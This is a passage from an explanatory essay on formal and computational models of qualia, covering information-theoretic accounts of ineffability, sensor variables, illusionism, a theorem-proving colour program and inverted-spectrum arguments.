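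Hoffman and Prakash assume qualia and try to derive physics. They say that their hypothesis, conscious realism, is precise and might turn out to be "precisely wrong". They report that the wave function of a free quantum particle has the same form as certain functions that describe how interacting agents behave in the long run. But similar mathematics often describes unrelated things, as when the same equation governs a swinging weight and an electrical circuit. Even a complete derivation of physics would not show how state r looks to the agent in it.

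### A score for how good it feels

In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) makes the narrower assumption that artificial agents might have experiences such as pain and pleasure, and asks how a designer could consider the quality of those experiences along with the agent's performance.

His model is a loop with four variables at each step. Sₜ is the state of the environment, Pₜ is what the agent perceives, Mₜ is everything about the agent that affects what happens later, and Aₜ is its action:

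Pₜ = f(Sₜ)

Mₜ ~ d(Mₜ₋₁, Pₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the new memory is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the old memory and the new perception. The action depends on the memory and affects the next state of the environment. In the usual models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, the theorist describes the environment in detail and scores the agent by the rewards it collects. Thomas makes rewards optional and adds a full description of the agent. He needs that description if the quality of an experience depends on what happens inside the agent, since two agents with equal rewards could be in very different internal states.

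The model so far contains no qualia. To improve an agent's experiences, a designer also needs a rule that takes what happens in M and returns a number for how good or bad it feels. For a clue to what such a rule might track, Thomas turns to the temporal difference error, a quantity that many learning agents calculate. Leaving out the discount that agents often apply to later rewards, it is

δ = r + V(new) − V(old)

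Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(old) is how much it had expected to receive from then on, and V(new) is how much it now expects to receive in the future. If an agent expected 10, receives 2 and now expects another 9, the error is 2 + 9 − 10 = +1, so things are going slightly better than it predicted. Neuroscientists have found that dopamine seems to play a similar role in parts of the human brain. Thomas suggests that if agents have qualia and similar states produce similar qualia, an agent with a positive error might feel something like what people feel when their dopamine rises.

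The analogy doesn't settle which formula to use. Suppose two agents each collect a total reward of 10, but one predicted 10 at the start and the other predicted 4. If neither changes how it predicts during the task, the intermediate predictions cancel out when we add up the errors. This leaves the total reward minus the first prediction, which is 0 for the first agent and 6 for the second. If we score an experience by this sum, a designer could improve an agent's life by making the agent pessimistic, without changing what it does or receives. If we score it by the rewards, the two agents did equally well. Each score has some appeal, since pleasant surprises feel good, but people can also enjoy a meal that is exactly as good as they expected.

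A psychologist could make some progress on this with people by asking participants how they feel while they win and lose small sums, and checking whether their answers follow the rewards, the errors or some mixture of the two. She could then look in an artificial agent for the quantity with the same causes and effects. But she couldn't measure whether the same role brings the same feeling. Thomas says that functionalism, as he understands it, needs an additional assumption here, for example that there can be no difference in qualia without a difference in mental states. Without some such assumption, the formula would give every agent a score, including agents that feel nothing.

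### Defining experience by what it does

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2025) claim to need no gap between function and feeling. *Towards Understanding and Dissolving the Hard Problem of Consciousness* describes agents whose next action depends on their present situation and on everything that has happened to them so far. Besides ordinary sensors, some of these agents have "mood sensors", which detect patterns in the agent's own processing, such as how often or how intensely some mechanism has been active. Moods are private and impossible to put into words, and in humans they correspond to "feelings, emotions, and qualia". The model's opening description therefore already includes qualia.

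Wiedermann and van Leeuwen later define the "experiential quality" of an event as the complete record of the agent's external, internal and mood sensations at that moment. The agent's "subjective experience" of the event is the effect that processing this record has on its internal structure and, indirectly, on what it does next. The event might be a long jump for an athlete or a sudden fall in temperature for a heating system. In the second case, the subjective experience would be whatever the fall changes in the system and its later behaviour. They allow that very simple devices, such as automatic doors, can work without any experiential qualities.

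They also offer a proof that zombies are impossible. It has three steps:

- An agent's "intrinsic" properties are properties of its behaviour, meaning the full set of input and output sequences that it could produce.
- If one agent has such a property and another lacks it, the two must behave differently in some possible situation.
- Experience is a property of this kind, so an agent without experience can't behave in every situation like an agent that has it.

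The second step follows directly from the definition in the first. The argument's main assumption is in the third, where Wiedermann and van Leeuwen identify the agent's experience with having a property that shows up in behaviour, such as reacting to damage. Anyone who accepts this has already agreed that a zombie is impossible, because a zombie would behave like a person in every situation. The step will therefore be rejected by those who believe zombies are possible, and also by supporters of integrated information theory, who think that two networks can behave identically although only one of them is conscious.

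Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's account of how experience arises is more informative. The agent keeps a catalogue of events it has met before. When a familiar event begins, the agent compares it with the stored pattern, predicts what will come next and prepares a response. New sensations keep refreshing the event's effects for as long as it lasts. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that this match between the remembered event and the present one generates the subjective experience. If "subjective experience" has the meaning they defined, this is true, since the comparison does affect the agent. If it means that the event feels like something, they need another argument, and they call this part of the account a "bold hypothesis". They support it with the physicist Max Tegmark's view that consciousness is how information feels when a system processes it in certain ways. But that is the position they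 are defending, so it isn't separate evidence.

They acknowledge some of these limits, saying that their answers to Chalmers hold only within their model and under their hypothesis, and that the general question remains open. They also describe what various agents experience, including a weather-forecasting system whose experience is "storm front approaching", but they explain that these descriptions are metaphors and that such systems are not conscious in the human sense.

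The S3Q ("simulated, situated, structurally coherent" qualia) framework defines qualia functionally, without claiming to dissolve the problem of explaining them. In *From S3Q Theory to Implementation* (Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues, 2026), a feature of what an agent senses counts as a quale if the agent has processed it, if it matters to what the agent is trying to do, and if the agent's world model can draw on it directly. For example, a photographer looking at a landscape notices reflections that most people miss, because her training has made them matter to her. Under this definition, the reflections are qualia for her but not for the people who miss them.

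The proposed agent divides what it senses into objects and learns to predict how each one will change. It also estimates how large its error will be, since a ball near the edge of a table is harder to predict than one lying on the floor. Its surprise is the actual error divided by the expected error. If it misjudges the ball's position by 4 centimetres, its surprise is 0.5 if it expected to be off by 8 centimetres, and 4 if it expected to be off by 1. Moderate surprise makes it pause, while great surprise makes it explore, or withdraw if it also expects something bad. It identifies its own body as the object that shares the most information with its motor commands.

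Grinberg and colleagues list predictions whose failure would count against the framework. Two agents with the same sensory inputs but different goals should divide up the world differently. An agent that only watches should be worse at finding its own body than one that moves. To make this a fair test, they want a second object that responds to the agent's movements, such as a tool or a mirror image, since otherwise the body would be the only candidate. These are good tests of whether the parts work together as planned, but neither passing nor failing them would show whether an agent feels anything. Grinberg and colleagues say that they use "qualia" in a "strictly operational" sense, and they leave the question of whether such an agent has subjective experience to future work.

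A functionalist would answer that if the definition is right, future work has nothing left to find. Once chemists know that a liquid is H2O, they don't need a further test to tell whether it is water. Likewise, if tasting coffee just is having a state with certain causes and effects, an agent with that state tastes coffee. The feeling that something might still be missing would show only that we can think about the same state in two ways.

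Chalmers rejects replacing the problem of experience with the problem of explaining how a system performs certain functions, because after we have explained how someone detects and responds to orange, we still have to explain the orange sensation. He admits that he can't prove this to anyone who disagrees. He reports that in informal surveys, both academics and students favour the view that there is a further problem by two or three to one. That doesn't settle who is right, but it means a functionalist can't present her definition as what everyone means by the word.

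Chemists defined water as H2O because they found that H2O accounts for what people already knew about the stuff in rivers and rain, not because the definition was convenient. A functional definition of qualia likewise has to fit the experiences people already know they have, which is hard to check even in ordinary cases. In Block's example of the pneumatic drill, the noise was irrelevant to the woman's goals while she was absorbed in conversation, so on the S3Q definition it was not yet a quale. If Block is right that she was hearing it all along, the definition leaves out something she felt, but her report at noon can't settle whether he is right.

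## Why would an agent find its own experience private and hard to describe?

A formal model should be able to explain what people say about experience, whether or not it can explain experience itself. Suppose Chase, the coffee taster, insists that nobody else can know how the coffee tastes to him, and gives up trying to put the taste into words. He is making phenomenal judgements, and an information-flow model might identify their causes.

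### Losing detail on the way to words

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino et al., 2023) proposes that experience is hard to describe because information is lost. It defines the richness of an experience as the amount of information in a conscious state X, and its ineffability as the amount that fails to reach a later stage Y, such as memory or speech. Richness is the entropy H(X) and ineffability is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), so an experience can be more or less ineffable.

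The agent with the three coloured lights loses information this way when it reports only "warm" or "cool". Its internal state M has an entropy of 1.54 bits. A listener who hears "cool" knows that the state is b. After "warm", which the agent says 75% of the time, the state is r with a probability of 60% and o with a probability of 40%, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The average loss is

H(M|R) = 0.75 × 0.97 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.73 bits

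Nearly half of the information in M never reaches the listener.

Ji and her colleagues think that in people, much of the loss happens before speech, in working memory, which keeps what someone is attending to available for a few seconds. They picture brain activity as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The point moves as the neurons affect one another. Some points in the space are attractors, where activity settles and stays until a new input or enough noise dislodges it. Each attractor has a basin, the region from which activity moves toward it. Basins don't overlap, so each attractor can work like a separate symbol, even though the activity that leads to it varies continuously.

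Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial network that Sussillo and Barak trained in 2013. The network had to keep track of the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. The trained network had developed eight attractors, one for each possible combination of signals. Human perception sometimes seems to settle in a similar way. People who look at a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that could be facing either of two ways, see it one way and then abruptly the other, but never a mixture.

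Suppose working memory starts in one of 16 equally likely states and settles into one of four attractors, each reached from four of the starting states. The starting state fixes the whole path, so the path contains 4 bits, but the attractor contains only 2. If a person has only two words for the attractors, each covering two of them, her report contains 1 bit. According to global workspace theory, the brain broadcasts only activity that it amplifies and sustains for roughly a tenth of a second or more. If that is right, speech and long-term memory receive the attractor but not the path.

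How much of the *experience* is lost depends on which of these stages it corresponds to. If she experiences the whole path, she forgets 2 of its 4 bits almost at once and loses another when she speaks. If she experiences only the attractor, she remembers all of it and loses 1 bit when she speaks. Ji and colleagues leave open which stage it is, since their model requires only that the path determines the experience.

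Ji and colleagues apply the model to an experiment by George Sperling. His participants saw a grid of letters briefly and could report only about four. But they could generally report any single row he prompted them for, so information about the whole grid must have survived until the prompt. They also said that they had seen more letters than they could name. Ned Block and others argue from results like this that experience is richer than working memory. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attractor might also encode an estimate of the size of its own basin, and therefore of how much detail it has replaced. A participant could then report correctly that there had been more letters, even if she was never conscious of what they were.

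This suggestion matters because losing information doesn't explain why anyone notices the loss. If a participant's memory kept four letters and no trace of the rest, she would think she had seen only four.

### More words

Some of this ineffability comes only from a coarse vocabulary. If we taught the agent to say "crimson" in state r, "amber" in state o and "cool" in state b, H(M|R) would fall to zero, so by definition its states would be fully describable. But a listener who hears "crimson" would learn only which of three states the agent is in, not what that state is like, if it is like anything.

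Ji and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Suppose that whenever Alice thinks about tennis, Bob thinks about Beethoven. Anyone who knows Bob's thought can then work out Alice's, so the conditional entropy is low, but Bob's experience is nothing like Alice's. For communication between people, they therefore prefer to use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces x. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. For a typical random string of that length, no program is much shorter than the string itself. The ineffability of an experience s, given a message m, is then K(s|m), the length of the shortest program that can reconstruct s from m.

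Bob doesn't have to start from the message alone, because his own brain is a guide to how Alice's works. On average over the experiences that could lie behind her message,

K(s | m, Bob) ≤ H(S|m) + K(Alice | Bob) + c

H(S|m) is the uncertainty that the message would leave for someone who knew exactly how Alice's brain works. K(Alice | Bob) is the length of the shortest program that derives the workings of her brain from the workings of his, and c is a constant. The upper bound on the loss is low if the two brains are similar, but high if Alice wants to tell Bob about red and he has been blind from birth. A high bound allows a large loss but doesn't prove that there is one. Still, the formula fits Nagel's observation that one person can know the quality of another's experience if the two are similar enough, and it makes privacy a matter of degree.

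Ji and colleagues add that experiences are "describable in principle". Their model treats an experience as a list of numbers, and a long enough message could give every number on the list, even to a listener who knew nothing about Alice.

Most philosophers who call experience ineffable mean a different difficulty, one that doesn't grow with the amount of detail. A computer screen needs only 24 bits to specify a colour, the equivalent of three characters of text. Alice can give Bob the exact code for a patch of red, and he still won't know how it looks to her. By contrast, nobody could describe every grain of sand in a photograph of a beach, but this doesn't make the beach seem private. Ji and colleagues could answer that the experience of red contains far more than 24 bits, because it comes with associations such as warmth and aggression. That may be true, but Bob can learn those associations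 from conversation and still not know how the red looks to Alice.

### One stimulus, several causes

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how much information the agent loses. He starts from a problem for any agent with a model of the world. The agent must update its model when a stimulus arrives, but the stimulus is only a pattern of activity in its receptors, and different causes can produce the same pattern. An oddly shaped stick in the grass can affect the eye in the same way as a snake, and a white surface under red light in the same way as a red surface under white light.

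A fixed rule that maps each stimulus to its most common cause would ignore what the agent already knows. Suppose an animal leaves a snake-like stick in a patch of grass and later comes back to check whether it has been moved. If the animal sees a snake-like shape, it should conclude that the stick is still there, even if a snake has taken the stick's place, because it can't tell the difference.

According to Schwarz, the standard solution in artificial intelligence is to add sensor variables to the world model. Each stimulus sets these variables to a particular value, whatever else the agent believes. Probabilities link that value to hypotheses about the world, and the agent can revise the probabilities as it learns. We can give the agent with the lights a sensor variable that takes the value r, o or b. When it takes the value r, what the agent should conclude depends on what it already believes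 about the lamp:

| Belief about the lamp | Sensor variable | Conclusion about the light |
|---|---|---|
| All three bulbs work | Certainly r | 89% red, 11% orange |
| The orange bulb has burnt out | Certainly r | Certainly red |
| The red bulb has burnt out | Certainly r | Certainly orange |

The agent is certain of r in all three cases, but r by itself doesn't imply that the light is red, or anything about the agent's own body. For example, this stimulus might always involve the release of glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. An agent that was unsure whether its cells were releasing glutamate would still be unsure after the stimulus, unless it had learned about the connection. Sensor variables are logically independent of the rest of the model, so the agent can combine any value of r, o or b with any physical hypothesis without contradicting itself.

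Now suppose the agent begins to think about its own perceptions. Whenever it sees a red light, it becomes certain of something. It can't be certain that the light is red, since the light might be orange, and it can't be certain of a fact about glutamate, which it may never have heard of. The agent therefore seems to have learned a further fact that no amount of physical information would have settled. Schwarz thinks there is no such fact. He calls the extra dimension of the model "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers, because it serves to help update the rest of the model, not to represent anything special in the world.

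This could explain why an agent finds its experience hard to describe. If asked what r is, it can say what usually causes r and which other values are similar, but neither is what it was certain of. It could also explain why experience seems private. An agent that meets others with the same design would naturally assume that they learn such facts too, and that each fact is available only to the agent having the experience. It might conclude that it can never be sure whether the others see red and green as it does.

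Schwarz also wants to account for an opposing intuition, that the link between pain and injury is not a coincidence. We can imagine a world in which burning one's fingers feels the way seeing a red flower feels to us, and vice versa, but it seems strange. His account allows for this intuition. An animal that sees a rock flying at its head has to duck before it works out what the object is, so a brain would benefit from fast routes directly from sensory values to urgent responses. It could also save effort by reusing sensory features to represent objects, so that a surface appears to have the very redness that vision registers. Such an agent could still suppose, without contradiction, that pain has nothing to do with injury, though its brain would always treat the two as closely connected.

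No experiment shows that human brains use sensor variables, but Schwarz argues that the method is so useful that it probably evolved. Many navigation programs already keep a raw measurement separate from their estimate of where they are, and nobody expects them to be puzzled by their measurements. This fits Schwarz's account, which predicts puzzlement only in agents that theorise about their own perceptions, as these programs do not. The same condition could explain the cross-cultural finding in *No Problem* that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread, because people might share the mechanism without ever asking the questions that make it puzzling. But it also makes the account harder to test, since someone who isn't puzzled is no evidence against it.

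### A program that can't name its colours

A programmer can at least check whether a design of this kind leads to the expected judgements. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small Python program that Buck Shlegeris wrote for this purpose. A user can either tell the program that it has "experienced" a colour or ask it a question. Each colour is a number from 0 to 255, and the numbers form a wheel, so 255 is next to 0. The program stores the colours in the order it receives them.

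To answer a question, the program passes a list of axioms representing its knowledge to Z3, software that proves theorems. The axioms include the size of the difference between any two colours, but not the numbers themselves. The program answers "yes" if Z3 can prove the statement, "no" if Z3 can disprove it, and "I don't know" if the axioms are consistent with both the statement and its opposite.

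Suppose the program receives the colours 20, 30 and 120. It can derive that the first is more like the second, 10 steps away, than the third, 100 steps away. But if we ask whether the first colour is 20, it outputs "I don't know", because other colours have the same distances between them. Examples are 70, 80 and 170, or 236, 226 and 136, which go round the wheel in the opposite direction. There are 512 sets of three colours that fit the information available to Z3. The program's axioms do imply that each colour has a definite value, so it "judges" that there is a fact about the first colour that it can't state.

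The program also concludes that inverted spectra are possible, in which one agent experiences red where another experiences green. One of its axioms is that other agents' colours stand in the same relations as its own. Z3 finds that two agents can have either the same experience of a given hue or different ones. This result depends on the colour wheel being perfectly symmetrical, which human colour space is not.

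The third judgement is that nobody can be mistaken about her own experiences. The philosopher François Kammerer proposes that people make this judgement because they are born with certain assumptions about how minds work. They assume that someone who has an illusion of something is in the same mental state as someone who really perceives it, except that the thing isn't there. This makes sense for an illusory dagger. But someone with an illusory pain would have to be in the same mental state as someone who really perceives her own pain, and anyone in that state is already in pain. The pain would be both present and absent, so people conclude that such an illusion is impossible. If Kammerer is right, they would reach this conclusion even if introspection often misled them.

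The program shows that a system can produce these judgements without any special ingredient, but it shows less about why people make them. It answers "I don't know" to any question its axioms don't settle, and it produces no judgement that colour is mysterious. Its belief that every colour has a definite value comes directly from an axiom. Shlegeris points out that most people assume others see colours as they do until somebody explains the inverted spectrum to them, and that the program's logic can't represent a belief that someone holds by default and later gives up. Muehlhauser had hoped that better versions would reproduce more and more features of human consciousness, until researchers struggled to name one that was missing. He decided not to continue, partly because most of the code was there to handle the theorem prover and revealed nothing about consciousness.

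Still, the program makes it easier to see what the account based on lost bits was missing. The program stores the number 20, but the part that answers questions can't access it. Muehlhauser quotes a similar idea from David Chalmers, who suggested in 1990 that by the time colour information reaches the parts of the brain that control speech, those parts can register that two patches differ but can't access the wavelengths or nerve signals that make them differ. A person can say only that one patch is red and the other green. Chalmers thought shape seems less strange than colour or taste because the visual system preserves much more information about it. We can explain how a square differs from a triangle by counting corners, but we have nothing similar to count for red and green.

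### The illusionist's proposal

Chalmers later named this kind of question the meta-problem of consciousness, which is the problem of explaining why people think consciousness poses a hard problem. Philosophers who disagree about consciousness can work on the meta-problem together, because a judgement has causes whether or not it is true.

Illusionists think a solution to the meta-problem would leave no hard problem to solve. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares experience to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Scientists who met someone who seemed to have this power could revise physics, explain the power by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Frankish recommends looking for the trick with phenomenal properties. In his view, introspection gives people a partial and distorted picture of complicated brain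 states, misrepresenting them as having simple, indescribable feels.

Illusionists have several comparisons for how this might work. Daniel Dennett compares what we find by introspection to icons on a screen, which are useful without being accurate, much as Hoffman and Prakash do for perceived objects. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey uses the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. A real wooden structure can look just like this triangle from one particular angle, and Humphrey suggests that certain brain states look equally impossible from the one angle that introspection provides.

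Frankish gives an argument for this view. If we can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without supposing that UFOs exist, we have a reason to doubt that they do. Likewise, if qualia are non-physical and brain processes fully explain why people believe in them, people would hold the same beliefs even if there were no qualia. Those beliefs would then not be evidence that qualia exist.

The argument works against non-physical qualia, but not against the view that a feeling is one of the brain processes that cause the belief. Similarly, we can explain a woman's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing how light bounces off the table into her eyes, and this gives her no reason to doubt that the table exists. Frankish raises a separate challenge to philosophers who hold this view. Most of them agree that feelings are not really private, intrinsic or impossible to describe,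 and he asks what is left of a feeling without those properties. If the answer is only that something in the brain makes people believe in feelings, he thinks these philosophers are illusionists too.

Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, accept that nothing has the features philosophers traditionally ascribe to qualia, but maintain that qualia still exist. They point out that philosophers usually define an illusion as perceiving a real object that is not as it appears, whereas in a hallucination there is no object. On these definitions, qualia are a hallucination in Frankish's theory and an illusion in theirs. Ancient people had false beliefs about gold, but they were still talking about gold. Similarly, Chrisley and Sloman propose that "qualia" refers to whatever information-processing states cause people to talk about qualia, even if they are wrong about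 what those states are like.

This disagreement is partly about words, since both sides could accept the same account of the brain and of why people find their experiences mysterious. Chrisley and Sloman think their version has an advantage because it doesn't have to deny that people have experiences, and it seems that only someone with experiences can suffer from an illusion or a hallucination. Frankish replies to this sort of worry by defining the illusion in terms of representation. A brain can represent itself as having a feeling that doesn't exist, just as a book can describe a dragon.

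### The judgement and the feeling

Many philosophers object that illusionists explain the wrong thing. If a woman has a toothache, a complete account of why she says it hurts would explain her words, and perhaps her beliefs, but not the hurting. Chalmers holds that the hurting is itself one of the facts a theory has to explain, not something we infer from her report. John Searle makes the related point that a stick can look like a snake without being one, but someone who seems to herself to be in pain is in pain.

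Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings here. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, nobody can seem to be in pain without feeling it. But illusionists mean that a person's brain represents her as having a painful feeling, and this representation can be false. Anyone who insists that no brain could represent a feeling without having one is assuming that illusionism is wrong.

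He also questions the idea that we know our feelings so directly that we can't be wrong about them. The woman has to represent her toothache to think about it, remember it or complain of it, and any process of representation can go wrong. Even if she had some perfect, direct contact with the pain, that would not make her thoughts or words about it certain.

This is a strong reply to anyone who claims certainty, but the objection doesn't need certainty. The woman might admit that she could be wrong about exactly how her tooth feels, as Chase may have been about his coffee, and still find it incredible that it doesn't feel like anything at all. Illusionists don't deny that she is in a state she badly wants to end. Frankish argues that if we knew everything about that state, including the reactions it sets off and how it seems to her when she introspects, we could not clearly imagine someone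 in the same state who lacked an inner life like hers. He acknowledges that illusionists still have to show how this could be true, a task he calls the illusion problem.

The lost bits, the sensor variables and the program's missing numbers might each help explain why someone would call a feeling private or indescribable, but none of these models explains why a false representation of pain would seem as vivid and awful as toothache does. An illusionist could reasonably say that these are early attempts, and that a theory that also described the woman's distress, her inability to think about anything else and her dread of the next twinge would seem less incomplete. A critic would answer that the theory could describe all of these reactions and still leave out what the woman is reacting to.

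### Is it true that it hurts?

Schwarz agrees with illusionists that there are no special phenomenal properties, but denies that people are wrong when they say they are in pain. He imagines a community of purely physical agents whose brains use sensor variables. When one of them burns her fingers, the variables take a certain value, and she becomes inclined to say a sentence, Q. Her language has no rule equating Q with any statement about nerves or behaviour, so a competent speaker could accept every such statement and deny Q without contradicting herself. Schwarz thinks "I am feeling pain" works roughly like this in English.

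Schwarz would say that the agent's utterance of Q is true, because she is in exactly the state in which the rules of her language make it appropriate. In a stricter sense, a sentence is true only if it represents the world as a certain way and the world is that way. Schwarz admits that Q may not be true in this sense, because he thinks the physical world is all there is, and Q may not represent it as any particular way. But for the same reason, Q isn't false either. In a blog post also titled *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, he compares his view to the theory that moral statements don't describe facts but are still proper to say and believe. He adds that an agent should not try to stop believing in her own pains, because her brain relies on these beliefs to update its picture of the world.

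A reader of the post questioned whether Schwarz needs the stricter sense of truth. Mathematical statements don't describe the physical world either, yet most people would call them true without qualification. The reader also suggested that physical facts might make pain reports true. "There is a chair here" doesn't mean the same as any statement about wood and screws, but the way the wood and screws fit together can make it true. Similarly, the state of the agent's brain could make it true that she is in pain, although she couldn't work this out from the meaning of "pain". Schwarz's explanation of why she finds her pain mysterious would still hold, but the pain would be as real as the chair.

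## Could two agents with the same information flow differ in qualia?

Shlegeris's program could not rule out that another agent sees green where it sees red. The program's perfectly symmetrical colour wheel contributed to this result, but the measures of information leave open a similar possibility for agents of almost any design.

### Crossed wires

Suppose two agents, Ann and Ben, watch the three-coloured lamp with the same kind of sensor as before. Each has three internal wires, r, o and b, and its internal state is whichever one is active. In Ann, a red reading activates wire r and a blue reading activates wire b. Ben's builder crossed these two connections, so a red reading activates wire b and a blue reading activates wire r. The builder also crossed the connections further along, so Ben still reports "warm" or "cool" for the same readings as Ann.

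| Light | Ann: r | Ann: o | Ann: b | Ben: r | Ben: o | Ben: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Orange | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's columns are Ann's with r and b exchanged. Mutual information is a sum with one term for each cell, and the order of the columns doesn't affect a sum, so 1.0 bit about the light reaches each agent's internal state. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling f of the internal states:

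I(S; f(M)) = I(S; M)

The data-processing inequality explains why. Turning M into f(M) can't add information about the light, and neither can turning f(M) back into M, so both carry the same amount. Ay and Polani's causal measure doesn't distinguish the agents either. If an experimenter activates the wires by hand, she finds that 0.81 bits flow from the internal state to the report in both agents.

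None of this shows that Ann and Ben have different experiences, or that they have any. If they do have experiences, the quality of an experience may depend on which wire is active, in which case red lights look to Ben the way blue lights look to Ann. Or it may depend only on what activates the wire and what the wire then causes, in which case each color looks the same to Ben as it does to Ann. The number of bits is the same on either hypothesis, so we can't use it to choose between them.

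### A symmetry for theories of experience

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, argues that theories of consciousness have to allow for such exchanges of qualia. Two people looking at a clear sky can check that they both call it "blue", that the same wavelengths reach their eyes, and perhaps that similar groups of neurons are active in their brains, but these checks don't establish that the sky looks the same to them. Kleiner calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method can establish whether two subjects share it, and he defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects of experience. In his view, an experiment that matches brain activity with the answer "green" therefore investigates how the activity depends on wavelength, not on what the subject experiences.

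Relations between qualia are easier to compare than the qualia themselves, since people can agree that red looks more like orange than like blue. Kleiner represents experience as a set of labels, E, together with the relations that subjects can agree on. Each subject can assign the labels to her own experiences in any way that gets the relations right. A relabelling that preserves every relation is an automorphism of E. The equivalence class of a label e, written [e], contains every label that an automorphism can substitute for e. Kleiner holds that ordinary scientific methods can identify the class but not which member of it a subject is experiencing.

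Suppose Ann has only two experiences, u and v, and all that anyone can say about them is that they differ. A theorist proposes that brain state 1 produces u and brain state 2 produces v. If Ann had chosen her labels the other way round, she would report v in state 1. The theory forbids this, although nothing about her brain or her experience would be different. Kleiner therefore requires a theory to have a symmetry. For every relabelling s, there must be a rule that turns each situation the theory allows into another that it allows:

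(e, p) → (s(e), p′)

Here e is the experience and p is the physical state, which may change along with the label. The full version applies to whole histories and to several subjects at once. In Ann's case, the rule turns "u with state 1" into "v with state 2". Kleiner compares this to general relativity, whose laws hold in any coordinates. In a theory with this symmetry, physical states can still determine qualia, but we can't read the theory as specifying which quale goes with state 1.

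The formula is puzzling because it changes the physical state. If Ann merely renames her experiences, her brain stays in state 1, and researchers can identify that state without her help. Kleiner notes that the formula can also describe a real change, in which Ann has a different experience and is in a different brain state. The formula is easier to understand that way, but it then expresses a view about how experience depends on the brain, and that view doesn't follow from anyone's freedom to choose labels.

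The requirement also has no effect if the space of experiences lacks symmetries. In the earlier example of similarity ratings, the distances between red, orange and blue were 2, 6 and 7, so swapping any of the labels would change the distances. Kleiner suggests in a footnote that ordinary science could study the qualities contained in unambiguous sequences of colours. But the relations between the colours would identify each one only by its place among the others, as in the maps built from similarity ratings.

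### Violets and marigolds

In 1690 John Locke described an early version of the inverted spectrum. He imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the same idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would sort flowers the same way and use "blue" and "yellow" for the same ones, so neither could discover the difference.

Sydney Shoemaker's argument starts with a woman who wakes up to find that grass looks red and tomatoes look green. She would notice at once and could tell us about it. If colours can be inverted within one person's life, it seems they could also differ between two people, one of whom has seen grass as red since birth. Ned Block and others use such cases against functionalism, because the two people's experiences would play the same roles but feel different. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, follows Block in noting that any difference in how the colours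 look would be enough for the objection, even without a full inversion.

Michael Tye points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the simplest version of the story doesn't threaten functionalism. If one person's experience represents a tomato as red and another's represents it as green, their experiences have different causal connections with things in the world, and so different functions. The objector needs two people whose experiences always represent the same colours but feel different. Representationalists deny that this is possible because they think what an experience represents determines how it feels.

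### Would anyone notice?

C. L. Hardin and Stephen Palmer have pointed out irregularities in human colour experience that would make most exchanges detectable. Yellow is most vivid when light, and blue when fairly dark. A darkened blue still looks blue, but a darkened yellow turns brown. People can tell apart more shades in some parts of the hue circle than in others, and they describe reds and yellows as warm and blues as cool. If Locke's second man saw lemons as deep blue, we would expect him to say that a lemon is darker than a sapphire.

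An undetectable colour swap would have to preserve all these relations. Palmer considered swapping red with green, and swapping blue with yellow and black with white together. But swapping red with green would turn orange into a yellowish green. English has a basic word for orange but none for yellowish green, so even this swap might disturb how people group colours.

The lamp example shows how an irregularity can break a symmetry. There are six ways to assign the labels r, o and b to Ann's three internal states, and all six give the same mutual information, 1.0 bit. But her states occur 45%, 30% and 25% of the time, so only the original assignment preserves the frequency of every label. Suppose somebody crosses Ann's wires overnight, so that wire r is active 25% of the time instead of 45%, but doesn't change her running count of how often each wire has been active. She would notice the drop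 within about 100 lights.

Ben would not notice anything, because his wires have been crossed since he was built and wire b has always been the common one. The frequencies show which wire responds to red lights, but not how it feels when that wire is active. An inversion from birth would also go undetected in people if all the irregularities were like this one.

Hardin's irregularities seem different, because lightness looks like part of what vivid yellow is like, in a way that being common does not. If that is right, no experience could have the quality of deep blue and also be as light as vivid yellow, and Locke's two men would eventually disagree about lemons. A defender of inversion could say that the second man calls lemons "light" because he learned the word from people pointing at lemons. But the second man would also have to match lemons with pale greys and not with dark ones, as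 other people do. His experience of grey would then have to be inverted too, and each repair of this kind makes the inversion more elaborate.

The irregularities count against exchanging familiar human colours, but Ben might still have a set of entirely unfamiliar qualities with the same irregular pattern. They also concern only human colours. If a creature's colours formed a symmetrical wheel, like the one in Shlegeris's program, two of them could be exchanged without changing the pattern. If such a creature is possible, the pattern of relations doesn't determine every quality in every possible mind, although it might come close to doing so in ours.

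### Two ways to multiply

Tye also offers the functionalist a way to explain how colours could look different to two people who apply the same colour words to the same things and form the same beliefs about them. Their brains may still differ in the details of their organisation, and the functionalist can say that one of these details is responsible. Similarly, two computers that always give the product of any two numbers are functionally identical in one sense, but they may run very different programs. One could multiply 6 by 7 by adding seven sixes, while the other looks up the answer in a table.

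This is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "the same information flow". Ann and Ben match in a model with four variables, but a model with more variables might show that wire b takes longer to switch off than wire r, so that red lights leave a longer trace in Ben than in Ann. Agents that match in one model can always turn out to differ in a finer one, and the functionalist only needs to claim that agents with different qualia differ at some level that matters.

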